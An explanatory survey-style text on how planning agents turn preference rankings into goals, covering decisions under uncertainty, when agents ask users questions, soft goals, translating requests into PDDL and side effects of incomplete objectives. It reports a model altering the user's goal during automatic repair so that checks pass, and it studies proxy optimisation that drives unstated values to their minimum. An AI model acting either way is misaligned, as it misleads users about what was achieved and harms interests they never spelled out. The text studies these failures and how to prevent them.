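where both quantities are weighted by how often the agent takes each action. In the courier trials, the success rates are 90% and 86%, which gives an action-influence of about 0.0005. If the part arrived in only 10% of the trials without a call, it would be 0.64. The measure is zero for an agent that always takes the same action, however effective that action is, so the agent has to vary its behaviour before anyone can measure its influence in this way.

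## Choosing goals when relevant facts are unknown

An agent finds its complete-knowledge goals by looking at the best worlds that fit the facts it can't change. This method works if the agent knows or can predict all of those facts, but otherwise it may lead the agent to the worst outcome in the ranking.

In the umbrella example, the owner ranks the outcomes from best to worst as dry weather without an umbrella, rain with one, dry weather with one, and rain without one. A robot that has no idea whether it will rain aims for the best outcome and leaves the umbrella behind. If it rains, the owner gets the worst outcome.

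### Optimistic and cautious goals

Boutilier adapts two rules from decision theory to cases like this. For each action, the agent lists every outcome that the unknown facts allow.

- Under the optimistic rule (maximax), it picks the action with the best possible outcome.
- Under the cautious rule (maximin), it picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

An optimistic or cautious goal is a proposition that every action chosen by the rule makes true.

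| Robot's choice | If it rains | If it stays dry | Best possible rank | Worst possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the umbrella | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Leave it behind | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An optimistic robot leaves the umbrella behind, and a cautious one brings it.

Boutilier proves that optimistic goals have the same formula as complete-knowledge goals, except that the agent no longer has to know every relevant fact. A designer who applies that formula when facts are missing is therefore using the optimistic rule, perhaps without realizing it. The optimistic rule is also easier to compute, because the agent can decide on one controllable proposition at a time, whereas under the cautious rule it may have to compare every combination of them.

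Optimism is defensible when the unknown facts depend on someone who wants the same outcome as the agent. If a helpful colleague will choose the meeting room after seeing what equipment the robot has brought, the robot can prepare for the best room and expect the colleague to pick it. Caution makes sense against an opponent, who will choose whatever is worst for the agent.

The weather doesn't work for or against the agent, so neither rule fits it well. Boutilier suggests that a cautious agent should at least allow for the possibility that the worst won't happen. If two routes are equally slow when a bridge is closed, but one is faster when the bridge is open, the agent should take that one. He also proves that if some action guarantees the best outcome the agent can hope for, whatever the missing facts are, then every action the cautious rule selects guarantees it too.

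### Treating likely beliefs as certain

Neither rule protects an agent from its own false expectations. Before applying either one, the agent rules out every world that conflicts with its expectations, so it doesn't consider unlikely disasters.

In Boutilier's example, an agent can run across a freeway or walk to a crosswalk. Running saves five minutes, and the agent believes that people who run across normally reach the other side safely. It treats a safe crossing as certain, so it runs. Without this belief or any other expectation about the traffic, a cautious agent would refuse to run, however small the risk.

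Boutilier calculates how much an agent can lose by treating its expectations as certain. The calculation uses three numbers:

- e is the probability that at least one of the agent's expectations is false.
- D is the difference in utility between the best and worst worlds in the ranking.
- d is the smallest difference in utility between neighbouring ranks.

Let A be the action that the agent derives as its goal, and let u be the utility of A if the expectations are true. If they are false, A may lead to the worst world in the ranking, so

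EU(A) ≥ (1 − e) × u + e × lowest utility.

No other action B can do better than u when the expectations are true, since the agent chose A as the best action for that case. If they are false, B may lead to the best world, so

EU(B) ≤ (1 − e) × u + e × highest utility.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

EU(B) − EU(A) ≤ e × (highest utility − lowest utility) = eD.

The agent therefore loses at most eD on average by choosing A.

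A stronger result holds if B is not one of the actions that achieve the derived goal. B is then at least one rank worse than A when the expectations are true, so u − d replaces u in the second line:

EU(B) − EU(A) ≤ eD − d(1 − e).

If d(1 − e) ≥ eD, the right-hand side is zero or less, and no alternative can beat the derived goal.

In the freeway example, suppose that saving five minutes is worth 5, being hit is worth −10,000 and using the crosswalk is worth 0. The unknown fact is whether a car is coming that would hit anyone who ran. D is then 10,005 and d is 5.

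| | e = 0.001 | e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of running | 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −5.005 | 0.9999 × 5 − 0.0001 × 10,000 = 3.9995 |
| Largest possible average loss, eD | 10.005 | 1.0005 |
| d(1 − e) | 4.995 | 4.9995 |
| Is the derived goal certain to be best? | no | yes |

The agent runs in both cases because its ranking and expectations are the same in each. The break-even risk is about 1 in 2,000, so running is a mistake when the risk is 1 in 1,000 and the right choice when it is 1 in 10,000.

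The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the crosswalk were just as dangerous as the freeway, running would be better at any level of risk, even where the condition fails.

The condition is also hard to meet. With 20 independent expectations that are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is 18%. A detailed ranking makes the condition even harder to meet, because separating outcomes that differ only slightly in utility makes d small. Boutilier assumes that the user puts outcomes of similar value in the same rank and leaves clear gaps between ranks. The proof also uses the same e for both actions, so it doesn't cover cases like disarmament, where the choice affects whether the expectation comes true.

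An agent that has only a ranking can't check the condition, because it doesn't know e, d or D. Boutilier's partial defence is that people usually consider the stakes before they state a default. Someone who knows that a robot will act on whatever it is told is unlikely to tell it that freeways are normally safe to run across. He also points out that a command can reveal how its author weighs risk against benefit. If a user tells the robot to run across the street to fetch coffee three minutes sooner, the robot can infer that the same risk is worth taking to meet a courier's deadline.

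### Weighing likelihood against importance

The cautious and optimistic rules ignore how likely each outcome is. Other qualitative methods use likelihood without exact probabilities, but most require the user to say how likelihood compares with importance.

Pearl rounds probabilities and utilities to orders of magnitude. He takes a small number ε and gives each world a surprise rank k, so that its probability is roughly εᵏ. An outcome with utility rank i is worth roughly 1/εⁱ if it is good and −1/εⁱ if it is bad. Multiplying probability by utility gives a magnitude of roughly (1/ε)ⁱ⁻ᵏ, so an outcome affects the decision only if i is greater than k.

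In his version of the umbrella example, being in the rain without an umbrella has rank −1 and everything else has rank 0. Rain is no surprise on a cloudy day (k = 0), so going without an umbrella has rank −1 and the agent ought to take one. On a clear day, rain has a surprise of 1, which cancels the harm, so the agent has no obligation to take an umbrella.

Pearl treats ε as infinitesimally small, but setting it to 1/10 shows how his method would handle the freeway. Being hit then has rank −4. A risk of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 3, which leaves −1, so the agent should use the crosswalk. At 1 in 10,000 the surprise is 4, which cancels out the harm, and the result depends on how the designer rounds the benefit of 5. Rounding it down to 1 gives it rank 0, so running ties with the crosswalk. Rounding it up to 10 gives it rank 1, so the agent should run. But rounding up also changes the result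 at 1 in 1,000, where the choice becomes "ambiguous" because the benefit and the harm now have the same rank. Pearl suggests treating ambiguous choices as bad, although he accepts that other attitudes are legitimate.

Possibilistic methods replace probability with a degree of possibility, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (not at all surprising). Amgoud and Prade (2004), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, measure how satisfactory each world is on the same scale, and define two values for an action:

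- Its pessimistic value is the minimum, over all worlds, of max(satisfaction, 1 − possibility).
- Its optimistic value is the maximum, over all worlds, of min(satisfaction, possibility).

The pessimistic value is less extreme than Boutilier's cautious rule. A world with possibility 0.1 can't bring the pessimistic value below 0.9, however bad that world is.

Amgoud and Prade calculate the pessimistic and optimistic values for the umbrella example. Suppose getting wet has a satisfaction of 0, carrying the umbrella 0.7, and staying dry without it 1. The day is cloudy, so rain has a possibility of 1. Bringing the umbrella has a value of 0.7 in both cases. Leaving it has a pessimistic value of 0, and its optimistic value equals the possibility of dry weather. A pessimistic agent therefore brings the umbrella, while an optimistic one leaves it only if the possibility of dry weather is above 0.7.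 This last step compares a degree of possibility with a degree of satisfaction, which makes sense only if the two scales match, as Amgoud and Prade assume.

In *Arguing for Decisions*, Bonet and Geffner (1996) had already objected that Pearl's method needs matched scales. They rank goals by importance alone, classify facts as likely, plausible or unlikely, and let the most important goal decide unless the agent is unlikely to achieve it. Their method is easy to use and explain, but they give an example in which it fails. A patient will die without treatment, and the only treatment has unpleasant side effects. If the treatment could plausibly work, the method recommends it. If the treatment is unlikely to work, the method counts death as the result either way and recommends against treatment, which spares the patient the side effects but removes a small chance of survival.

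If death is 100 times as bad as the side effects, the treatment is worth having whenever its chance of working is above 1%. That includes chances most people would call unlikely. Bonet and Geffner accept that their model can detect such cases, because a small change in one label reverses the decision, but that it can't resolve them.

A ranking of outcomes can't resolve them either, as the repair shop's choice between getting part A now and waiting for both parts showed. These two owners rank the umbrella outcomes in the same order:

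| Outcome | Owner who mainly hates getting wet | Owner who mainly hates carrying things |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no umbrella | 100 | 100 |
| Rain, umbrella | 90 | 30 |
| Dry, umbrella | 80 | 20 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0 | 0 |

To maximize expected utility, the robot should bring the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 18% for the first owner and above 73% for the second. Any rule that uses only the ranking and the chance of rain gives both owners the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them whenever the chance is between those two figures.

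### The value of an observation

The agent may be able to find out the missing fact instead of choosing a rule for acting without it. Boutilier says that an observation has value if at least one of its possible results would change what the agent does. A cautious robot that plans to bring the umbrella should phone the weather office, because it could leave the umbrella behind if it learned that the day would be dry. Finding out the umbrella's colour has no value, because no answer would change the robot's plan.

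A cautious agent changes its plan when it learns that the worst case can't happen, while an optimistic agent does so when it learns that the best case can't happen.

Observations that are worthless separately can be valuable together. Suppose the robot can check one forecast for the morning and another for the afternoon. A dry forecast for only one of them wouldn't justify leaving the umbrella behind, because it might rain during the other. If both forecasts are dry, the robot can leave it. An agent that evaluated each check on its own would make neither.

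With only a ranking, the agent can compare two observations by how good its worst outcome would be after good news from each, but it needs numerical utilities to tell whether either is worth making. For the owner who hates getting wet, bringing the umbrella has an expected utility of 85 when the chance of rain is 50%. With a perfect forecast, the robot would bring it only on rainy days, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. The forecast therefore adds 10, and the robot should get it if doing so lowers utility by less than that.

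Asking the user is a form of observation too, and it can reveal preferences as well as facts. The same reasoning can justify letting a person stop the agent, since the decision to stop it is also informative. A question is worth asking if an answer could change the agent's action, the user is likely to know the answer, and the expected benefit outweighs the interruption. The agent should ask before it does anything that depends on the answer.

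### Whether language-model agents ask

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can decide whether to ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested this on programming tasks and found that models struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user about incomplete instructions, their performance improved by up to 74%.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask the user questions when a task is missing information. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete tasks, and gave each agent a tool for asking the user. Another language model played the user and answered from the original instructions. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

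| Model | Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking questions often helped when instructions were incomplete. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved each of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks at least once in three attempts. With incomplete instructions, it solved 47% of them when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could.

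But asking more often isn't always better. In 20 of the 100 incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks, agents had reliably worked out the missing information in earlier trials, so asking there had little value. GPT-5.2 must have asked in most of those too, and it gained less per question than any other model on that benchmark. Asking rarely isn't necessarily a fault either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete coding tasks without being able to ask, and having a tool for asking didn't improve this figure.

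Models can also take into account how much a question burdens the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one version of the test that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in another that the user was a busy executive. Across 300 attempts at each version, it asked 266 questions in the first and 124 in the second. Its results still improved about two-thirds as much in the second version, so the questions it dropped were on average less useful than those it kept.

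These rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also used incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, all far below the rates in the table. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then an agent may already have done work that the answer makes useless.

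Newer models also often fail to ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). Each of its 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs of the incomplete versions with a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

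The agents received no replies to their questions. To estimate how answers would have changed the results, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task without breaking any constraint, including those it has not seen.

| Version of the task | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had answered |
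|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero is partly due to the scoring, since agents can't be expected to follow a rule nobody told them. The small estimated gain in that row is more informative, because it reflects how rarely they asked. Agents have a reason to ask about a missing goal, because they often can't finish without it, but they can complete a task without noticing that a constraint is missing.

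Training can help a model choose better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about programming tasks, favouring questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. As in Pu and colleagues' experiment, the user was simulated. Real users may be slower to reply or unsure what they want.

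An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response in research agents from two others, asking a question and not noticing that information is missing. If the assumption is right, the user doesn't have to reply. This approach suits work that is easy to redo, such as a draft report, but if the agent is about to delete files, the user may read the assumption too late to correct it.

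## Passing goals to a planner and revising them

After deriving a goal, an agent passes it to a planner, which looks for actions that would achieve it. The search may show that the goal was a poor choice, either because no plan achieves it or because the drawbacks of every plan outweigh the value of achieving the goal.

### The circle between goals and plans

An agent needs a goal before it can plan. But to derive a sensible goal, it has to know what it can achieve, and often it can find that out only by looking for a plan. Boutilier calls this "something of a paradox". The agent could avoid this by preparing a plan for every proposition in every situation, but then it could look up the right plan without deriving a goal and planning for it.

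His answer is to start from rough judgements of ability. If a designer lists "the owner has tea" as controllable, the robot assumes that it can find some way to bring tea without disturbing anything else on the list. The agent then works in a loop:

1. Derive a goal from the preferences, the fixed facts and the rough list of abilities.
2. Pass the goal to the planner, which looks for concrete actions.
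3. If the planner finds a plan, carry it out.
4. If it doesn't, record that this combination is impossible and go back to step 1.

On a rainy day, the office robot's goals were tea and a high thermostat setting. Suppose the kitchen and the thermostat are at opposite ends of the building, and the robot has time to reach only one before its owner arrives. The planner can't find a plan that achieves both goals, so the robot rules out the worlds with both tea and a high setting. The best rainy worlds that remain have tea and a low setting, so the new goal is to bring tea.

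The robot has to store this failure separately from its other beliefs. "Not both tea and a high thermostat" contains only propositions the robot controls, so it is controllable under Boutilier's definition. His procedure for complete-knowledge goals would discard it, and the robot would derive the same impossible goal again. The robot should also record why the planner failed, because running out of time does not show that no plan exists.

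Boutilier calls his account of the loop brief and "no doubt vague". He expects agents to need to repeat the loop only a few times if their rough judgements are accurate, and he expects the distinction between deriving goals and planning to blur as the model of action becomes more realistic. Planners that accept preferences directly choose goals and actions together, which has largely removed the distinction.

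### Goals that are not worth reaching

Boutilier's loop revises a goal only after a failure, so it keeps any goal that is achievable but too expensive. Suppose delivering part A is worth 6 and costs 4, while delivering part B is worth 7 and costs 3. The robot has time for only one trip, so delivering both parts requires hiring a courier and costs 10 in total.

| Plan | Value of the goals met | Cost | Net value |
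|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Deliver B | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Deliver both | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The robot should deliver only B. On its own, each delivery is worth more than it costs, so an agent that judged the goals one at a time would pursue both. But adding A to a plan that already delivers B costs another 7 and is worth only 6. Unless the designer had included cost among the propositions that describe each world, an agent using Boutilier's loop would also deliver both, because the worlds with both parts delivered would rank highest and the planner would succeed at the first attempt.

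In planning research, A and B are soft goals, which the planner may leave unmet, while a hard goal is one that every acceptable plan must achieve. The planner looks for the plan with the highest utility:

utility of a plan = total value of the soft goals it meets − cost of its actions

With 20 soft goals, there are more than a million subsets to choose from, and the cost of achieving one is unknown until the planner finds a plan for it.

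### Turning soft goals into ordinary goals

Researchers built special planners for this problem. Keyder and Geffner (2014, first published in 2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, prove that they didn't need to. Any planner that can minimize the cost of its actions can also handle soft goals, once a program has rewritten the problem as follows:

1. For each soft goal, add a new hard goal, which we can call "A is settled" or "B is settled".
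2. Add an action "collect A", which settles A at no cost but requires A to be true.
3. Add an action "forgo A", which also settles A. It requires A to be false and costs as much as A is worth. Do the same for B.
4. Add a free action, "end", that the planner must take before it can collect or forgo anything. After it, none of the original actions are available.

A plan for the new problem consists of a plan for the old one, then "end", then one "collect" or "forgo" for each soft goal. Its cost is the cost of the original actions plus the value of every goal the planner gave up, so

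cost of the new plan = total value of all soft goals − utility of the old plan.

The total value is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost new plan corresponds to the old plan with the highest utility. In the delivery example the total is 13, and the four plans in the table now have costs of 13, 11, 9 and 10. The best plan is again to deliver only B, at a cost of 9.

Keyder and Geffner tried this on 180 problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. The best planner with built-in support for soft goals solved 71 of them, while the best ordinary planner solved 78 of the rewritten versions. In a second test, the planners had 30 minutes to find the best plan they could. The ordinary planner LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, in 97 of 110 problems, compared with 34 for its nearest rival. The figures show that the method was practical, but the planners are too old for the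 figures to show which planner is best today.

The same method covers penalties and compound conditions. For the assembly line, which can't use one part alone, someone could attach a value to "both parts arrive" and a penalty to "exactly one part arrives". But someone still has to supply values on the same scale as the costs, because a ranking of worlds doesn't include such values.

### Preferences about the course of a plan

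Planning researchers usually write problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file describes the kinds of objects, the facts that can be true of them and the available actions. A problem file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

A user may care about what happens along the way as well as the final state. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended PDDL so that users can require a condition to hold always, at some point, at most once or within a certain time. For example, a haulage company can ask that no truck visit the same place twice. The company can make each condition hard or soft, with a penalty for breaking a soft one.

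Suppose the penalties for violating three preferences are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11, and one that violates the second and third scores 6. The planner minimizes the total penalty, so it chooses the second plan.

Small differences in how a designer writes a preference can change its meaning. Gerevini and Long express the wish that all the tourists on a trip visit Paris in two ways, as a single preference that everyone goes and as a separate preference for each tourist. If nine out of ten tourists get to Paris, both versions count one violation. If nobody gets there, the first still counts one violation but the second counts ten. With the first version, a planner that can't get all ten to Paris does no better by taking some of them than by taking none.

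*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extends the rewriting method to preferences about what happens during a plan, so ordinary planners can handle these too.

### When several plans are left

If one plan satisfies every preference that another does and at least one more, the other plan is dominated, and the planner can reject it without any numbers. Gerevini and Long use penalties for the harder case, in which each plan satisfies a preference that the other doesn't. If the user hasn't given any penalties, the agent can only discard the dominated plans and has no grounds for choosing among the undominated ones. A CP-net can leave two outcomes unranked in the same way.

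Suppose the robot knows what the deliveries cost but not what they are worth. All four plans are then undominated. If the user says that B is worth at least as much as A, delivering only A for 4 becomes dominated, because delivering only B is at least as good and costs 3. The robot can then offer the user three options: nothing, B for 3, or both for 10. It should show them together instead of asking about one part at a time, because B alone is worth nothing to the assembly line but the pair might be worth 10.

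This works when the list is short. With many independent deliveries, the agent would have to ask general questions first, as the robot did about A and B, and then show a few plans that differ in ways the user is likely to care about.

Another approach is to fix an order of priority in advance. *Decision-Theoretic GOLOG with Qualitative Preferences* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2006) gives the example of Fiona, who is flying from Toronto to Edinburgh for work and must leave and return within set dates. She would rather not connect through Heathrow, and wants a hotel near the castle, or near the airport if she lands late. She also wants to save money, but would pay $100 more for a direct flight. The paper's program first finds the plans that best satisfy her preferences about airports and hotels, taken in order of importance, and then picks the best value among them.

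This always produces a choice, but it gives some preferences unlimited weight. The program will avoid Heathrow even if doing so adds $2,000 to the fare. Fiona said only that she "would prefer not to" connect there, so she would probably want to see the cheaper route before the program booked anything. Fritz and McIlraith note that their framework also allows other priorities.

### From a request to a formal goal

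Few users can write PDDL, so developers now use language models to translate their requests. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, did this for video game testing at their company, Filuta AI. Their prompt contains the domain file, a list of the objects and the tester's request. The model must reply with either a formal goal or the words "Goal cannot be expressed" and a short explanation. This can happen, for example, when the request is too ambiguous or the domain file has no term for what the tester wants.

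They tested six models from 2025 on 90 requests, half of which could not be expressed. Their colleagues wrote the requests, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The models answered 92% to 96% of the requests correctly. The highest and lowest scores differ by about four requests, which is too few to show which model is best.

Across all six models, only one reply had invalid syntax. Models refused 9 times to translate a request that they could have expressed as a goal, and 18 times they wrote a goal for a request that could not be expressed. The second error is worse because the planner will pursue the wrong goal, whereas after a wrong refusal the user can rephrase the request. An earlier version of the prompt produced many more of these wrong goals, until Balyo and colleagues added the reasons why a request might be impossible to express.

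### Output that parses, can be solved and means what the user asked

A translation parses if it follows the rules of PDDL, and it is solvable if a planner can find a plan for it. It should also mean what the user asked for, which neither parsing nor solvability guarantees.

In early 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* found that most models struggled to turn descriptions into fully correct PDDL. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against all three standards. Each model received a domain file and a description in English, and wrote the whole problem file, including the starting state. If the file failed an automatic check, the model could repair it up to twice. The table shows the results on about 60 problems from the Planetarium benchmark, which can test whether two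 problem files mean the same thing.

| Model | Parses | Solvable | Equivalent to the correct file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More than half of GPT-4.1-mini's solvable files therefore described the wrong problem. The strongest models have almost closed the gap on these tasks, but the tasks are simple, such as stacking blocks. Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that the task descriptions are closer to PDDL than ordinary speech is.

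On 60 problems that also involved time or numerical quantities, a planner could solve every file GPT-5.5 wrote, but only four matched the reference file exactly. For Claude Opus 4.7, 25% matched. Exact matching is a stricter test than solvability, because a file can differ from the reference and still be a fair reading of the description. But some differences matter. One recurring error was leaving out the quantity to be minimized, such as fuel, which means a planner can reach the goal by a wasteful route.

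Other recent benchmarks mainly test whether the plans work. *PDDLCoder* (2026) runs them in simulated environments, on 711 problems in 23 domains, and explicitly does not claim that the generated PDDL is equivalent to the original. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a planner can still solve the generated PDDL as the number of objects grows. A system can mistranslate a goal and still score high on either benchmark.

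### Catching a valid goal that is wrong

Suppose a user asks for parts A and B at location L, and the model writes "A is at L or B is at L". The file parses, and the planner finds a plan that delivers only the part that is easier to move. Validation software then confirms that the plan achieves the written goal, but none of these steps compares that goal with the user's request.

A designer can catch the error by testing the goal on worlds for which the user's answer is known. This example has four worlds, and the faulty goal accepts "only A arrives", which the user would reject. A larger problem has too many worlds to check them all, but the designer can pick a few that come close to satisfying the request without doing so, and see whether the goal excludes them. The plan can also reveal the error. An empty plan means the goal was already true at the start, and a surprisingly short one may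 mean the model dropped a condition.

A developer can also give the model less to translate. Balyo and colleagues take the starting state directly from the game, so the model writes only the goal. Many of the errors that Rosa and colleagues found were in the starting state, such as a missing fact about a ball's location.

Using a second language model as a critic to compare the file with the request can be unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. When GPT-5.5 wrote the Planetarium files, the critic eventually accepted all of them, including the 7% that were not equivalent to the correct file. Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the formal problem back to the user, but they have not yet tested this. The explanation should come from the PDDL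 file alone, because a model that is also given the original request may just repeat it.

Automatic repair can make a translation worse. On one set of delivery and satellite problems, repair raised the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that passed every check from 40% to 42%, but the share that matched the reference file fell from 67% to 57%. Under the repair prompt, the model must stay faithful to the description and also make sure that the goal is reachable. If the user has asked for something impossible, the model can't do both, and changing the goal is the easier way to pass the checks. When the planner fails on a correct translation, the agent should report the failure to the user or derive the next best goal from the user's preferences, instead of repairing the translation.

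## Failures from preferences that were never stated

Even a perfect translation of a request contains only what the user thought to mention. Boutilier assumes that users have no other preferences, so that they don't have to list the many things they are indifferent to. He compares this to the frame problem, the difficulty of describing an action by listing only what it changes and not everything it leaves alone.

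When an agent predicts the result of an action, it assumes that unlisted facts stay as they are, but when it chooses an action, it is free to change any fact that the user hasn't ranked.

### How indifference leads to harm

The robot that has to move equipment before painting a part has no reason to avoid location F, in front of the fire exit, but it may still pick D or E by chance. If the user adds a preference for finishing quickly, and F is a metre closer than the others, the robot will block the exit every time. It would do so even to save a hundredth of a second, because it places no value on a clear exit.

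A blocked exit is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its goal neither requires nor rules out. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, think researchers in classical planning have largely overlooked the problem. One possible reason is that designers write each planning domain by hand for a specific task and often leave out the terms needed to describe side effects. If a domain has no term for a fire exit, for example, the planner can't take into account whether its plan blocks one. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future planners.

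Users also find it hard to notice what they have left out. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates why with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The device can't process English, so he specifies the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck.

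A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so the owner doesn't think to forbid it. Each patch rules out only one bad plan. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no safe wish "smaller than an entire human morality".

That conclusion depends on how powerful the device is. The pump can bring about almost anything physically possible, whereas a robot that can only carry parts has fewer ways to go wrong. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay is about how much an AI system would have to value, and that he never meant to claim that such a system couldn't predict or understand what people value. A language model may correctly predict that people want fire exits kept clear, but this helps keep an exit clear only if the model uses that prediction when it derives its goals.

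### When an omission becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete objective must eventually harm the user. In its model, the world has several attributes, and the user wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once the agent has used up any that are spare, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The agent receives a proxy for what the user wants, based on only some of the attributes, and raises it as far as it can.

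They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could still convert some of it into something the proxy includes.

This may do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the user's utility ends up below any level we care to name, whichever attributes the proxy omits:

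- If the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad for the user. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The proof starts with the set of possible states that give the user a utility of at least u. By the first condition, one of these states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the agent can raise the score further by taking a little from an omitted attribute and adding it to one that the proxy counts. The highest scores therefore lie outside the set, where the user's utility is below u.

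For example, suppose the user's utility is √a + √b, the agent knows only about a, and a and b can't add up to more than 10. The world starts at a = 4 and b = 4, which leaves 2 units spare.

| a | b | User's utility | Where the agent gets the extra a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | – |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | spare units |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | b |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | b |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | b |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | b |

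The agent sees a improve in every row. The user's utility rises at first, then falls below where it began.

The loss depends on both conditions of the theorem. If something prevented b from falling below 2, the agent would stop at (8, 2) and the user would still be better off than at the start. If utility were a + b, exchanging one for the other would leave it unchanged. The loss occurs because each extra unit of a adds less utility than the one before, while each lost unit of b removes more. The loss is limited in this example because b can't fall below zero, where √b is also zero. If the user valued b at ln(b) instead, utility would fall without limit as b approached zero.

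Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a service that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but gives the system only the first two. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The curves come from an invented formula, so we can't use them to estimate how soon utility would start to fall in a real service.

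### Why early success is no evidence of safety

In the example, the agent gets from 4 to 6 by using spare resources. A designer who tests it that far will find the user better off after every step. The test would give the same result however much the user cared about b, so it can't show what the agent will do when the spare units run out.

Comparing the result with the starting point stays misleading for even longer. At (8, 2) the user is still better off than at the start, although half of b is gone. A more capable agent, or the same agent with more time, gets further down the table, so improving an agent can make its results worse even when its objective hasn't changed.

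Designers can respond by limiting how hard the agent optimizes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier proposals for doing this. Here they would stop the agent at a = 6. But to pick that number they would have to know about b, in which case they could have put it in the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. In the first, the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain for the user. The agent in the example would then stop at (6, 4). They concede that it is difficult to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

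In the second, the user changes the objective at regular intervals. At (6, 4), another unit of b is worth more to the user than another unit of a, so the user can tell the agent to increase b, then stop it at (5, 5), which has the highest possible utility, 4.47. This works only if the user can see what is happening to b and the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the user checks. The agent must also not waste resources. If it might destroy a large amount of b for a tiny gain in a, the user can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

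### Telling the agent what not to disturb

Designers can also protect particular things by name. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. They propose two kinds of constraint.

A "dont-disturb" constraint applies throughout the plan and takes priority over the goal. For the disk, it could require that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The agent doesn't have to put right anything that was already wrong. It only has to make sure that whatever satisfied the constraint at the start still does so after every action. Before adding an action that could break the constraint, the planner tries the following:

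1. Check whether the harmful effect was already present at the start. If so, the action makes nothing worse.
2. If the action is harmful only in certain circumstances, make sure that those circumstances don't arise.
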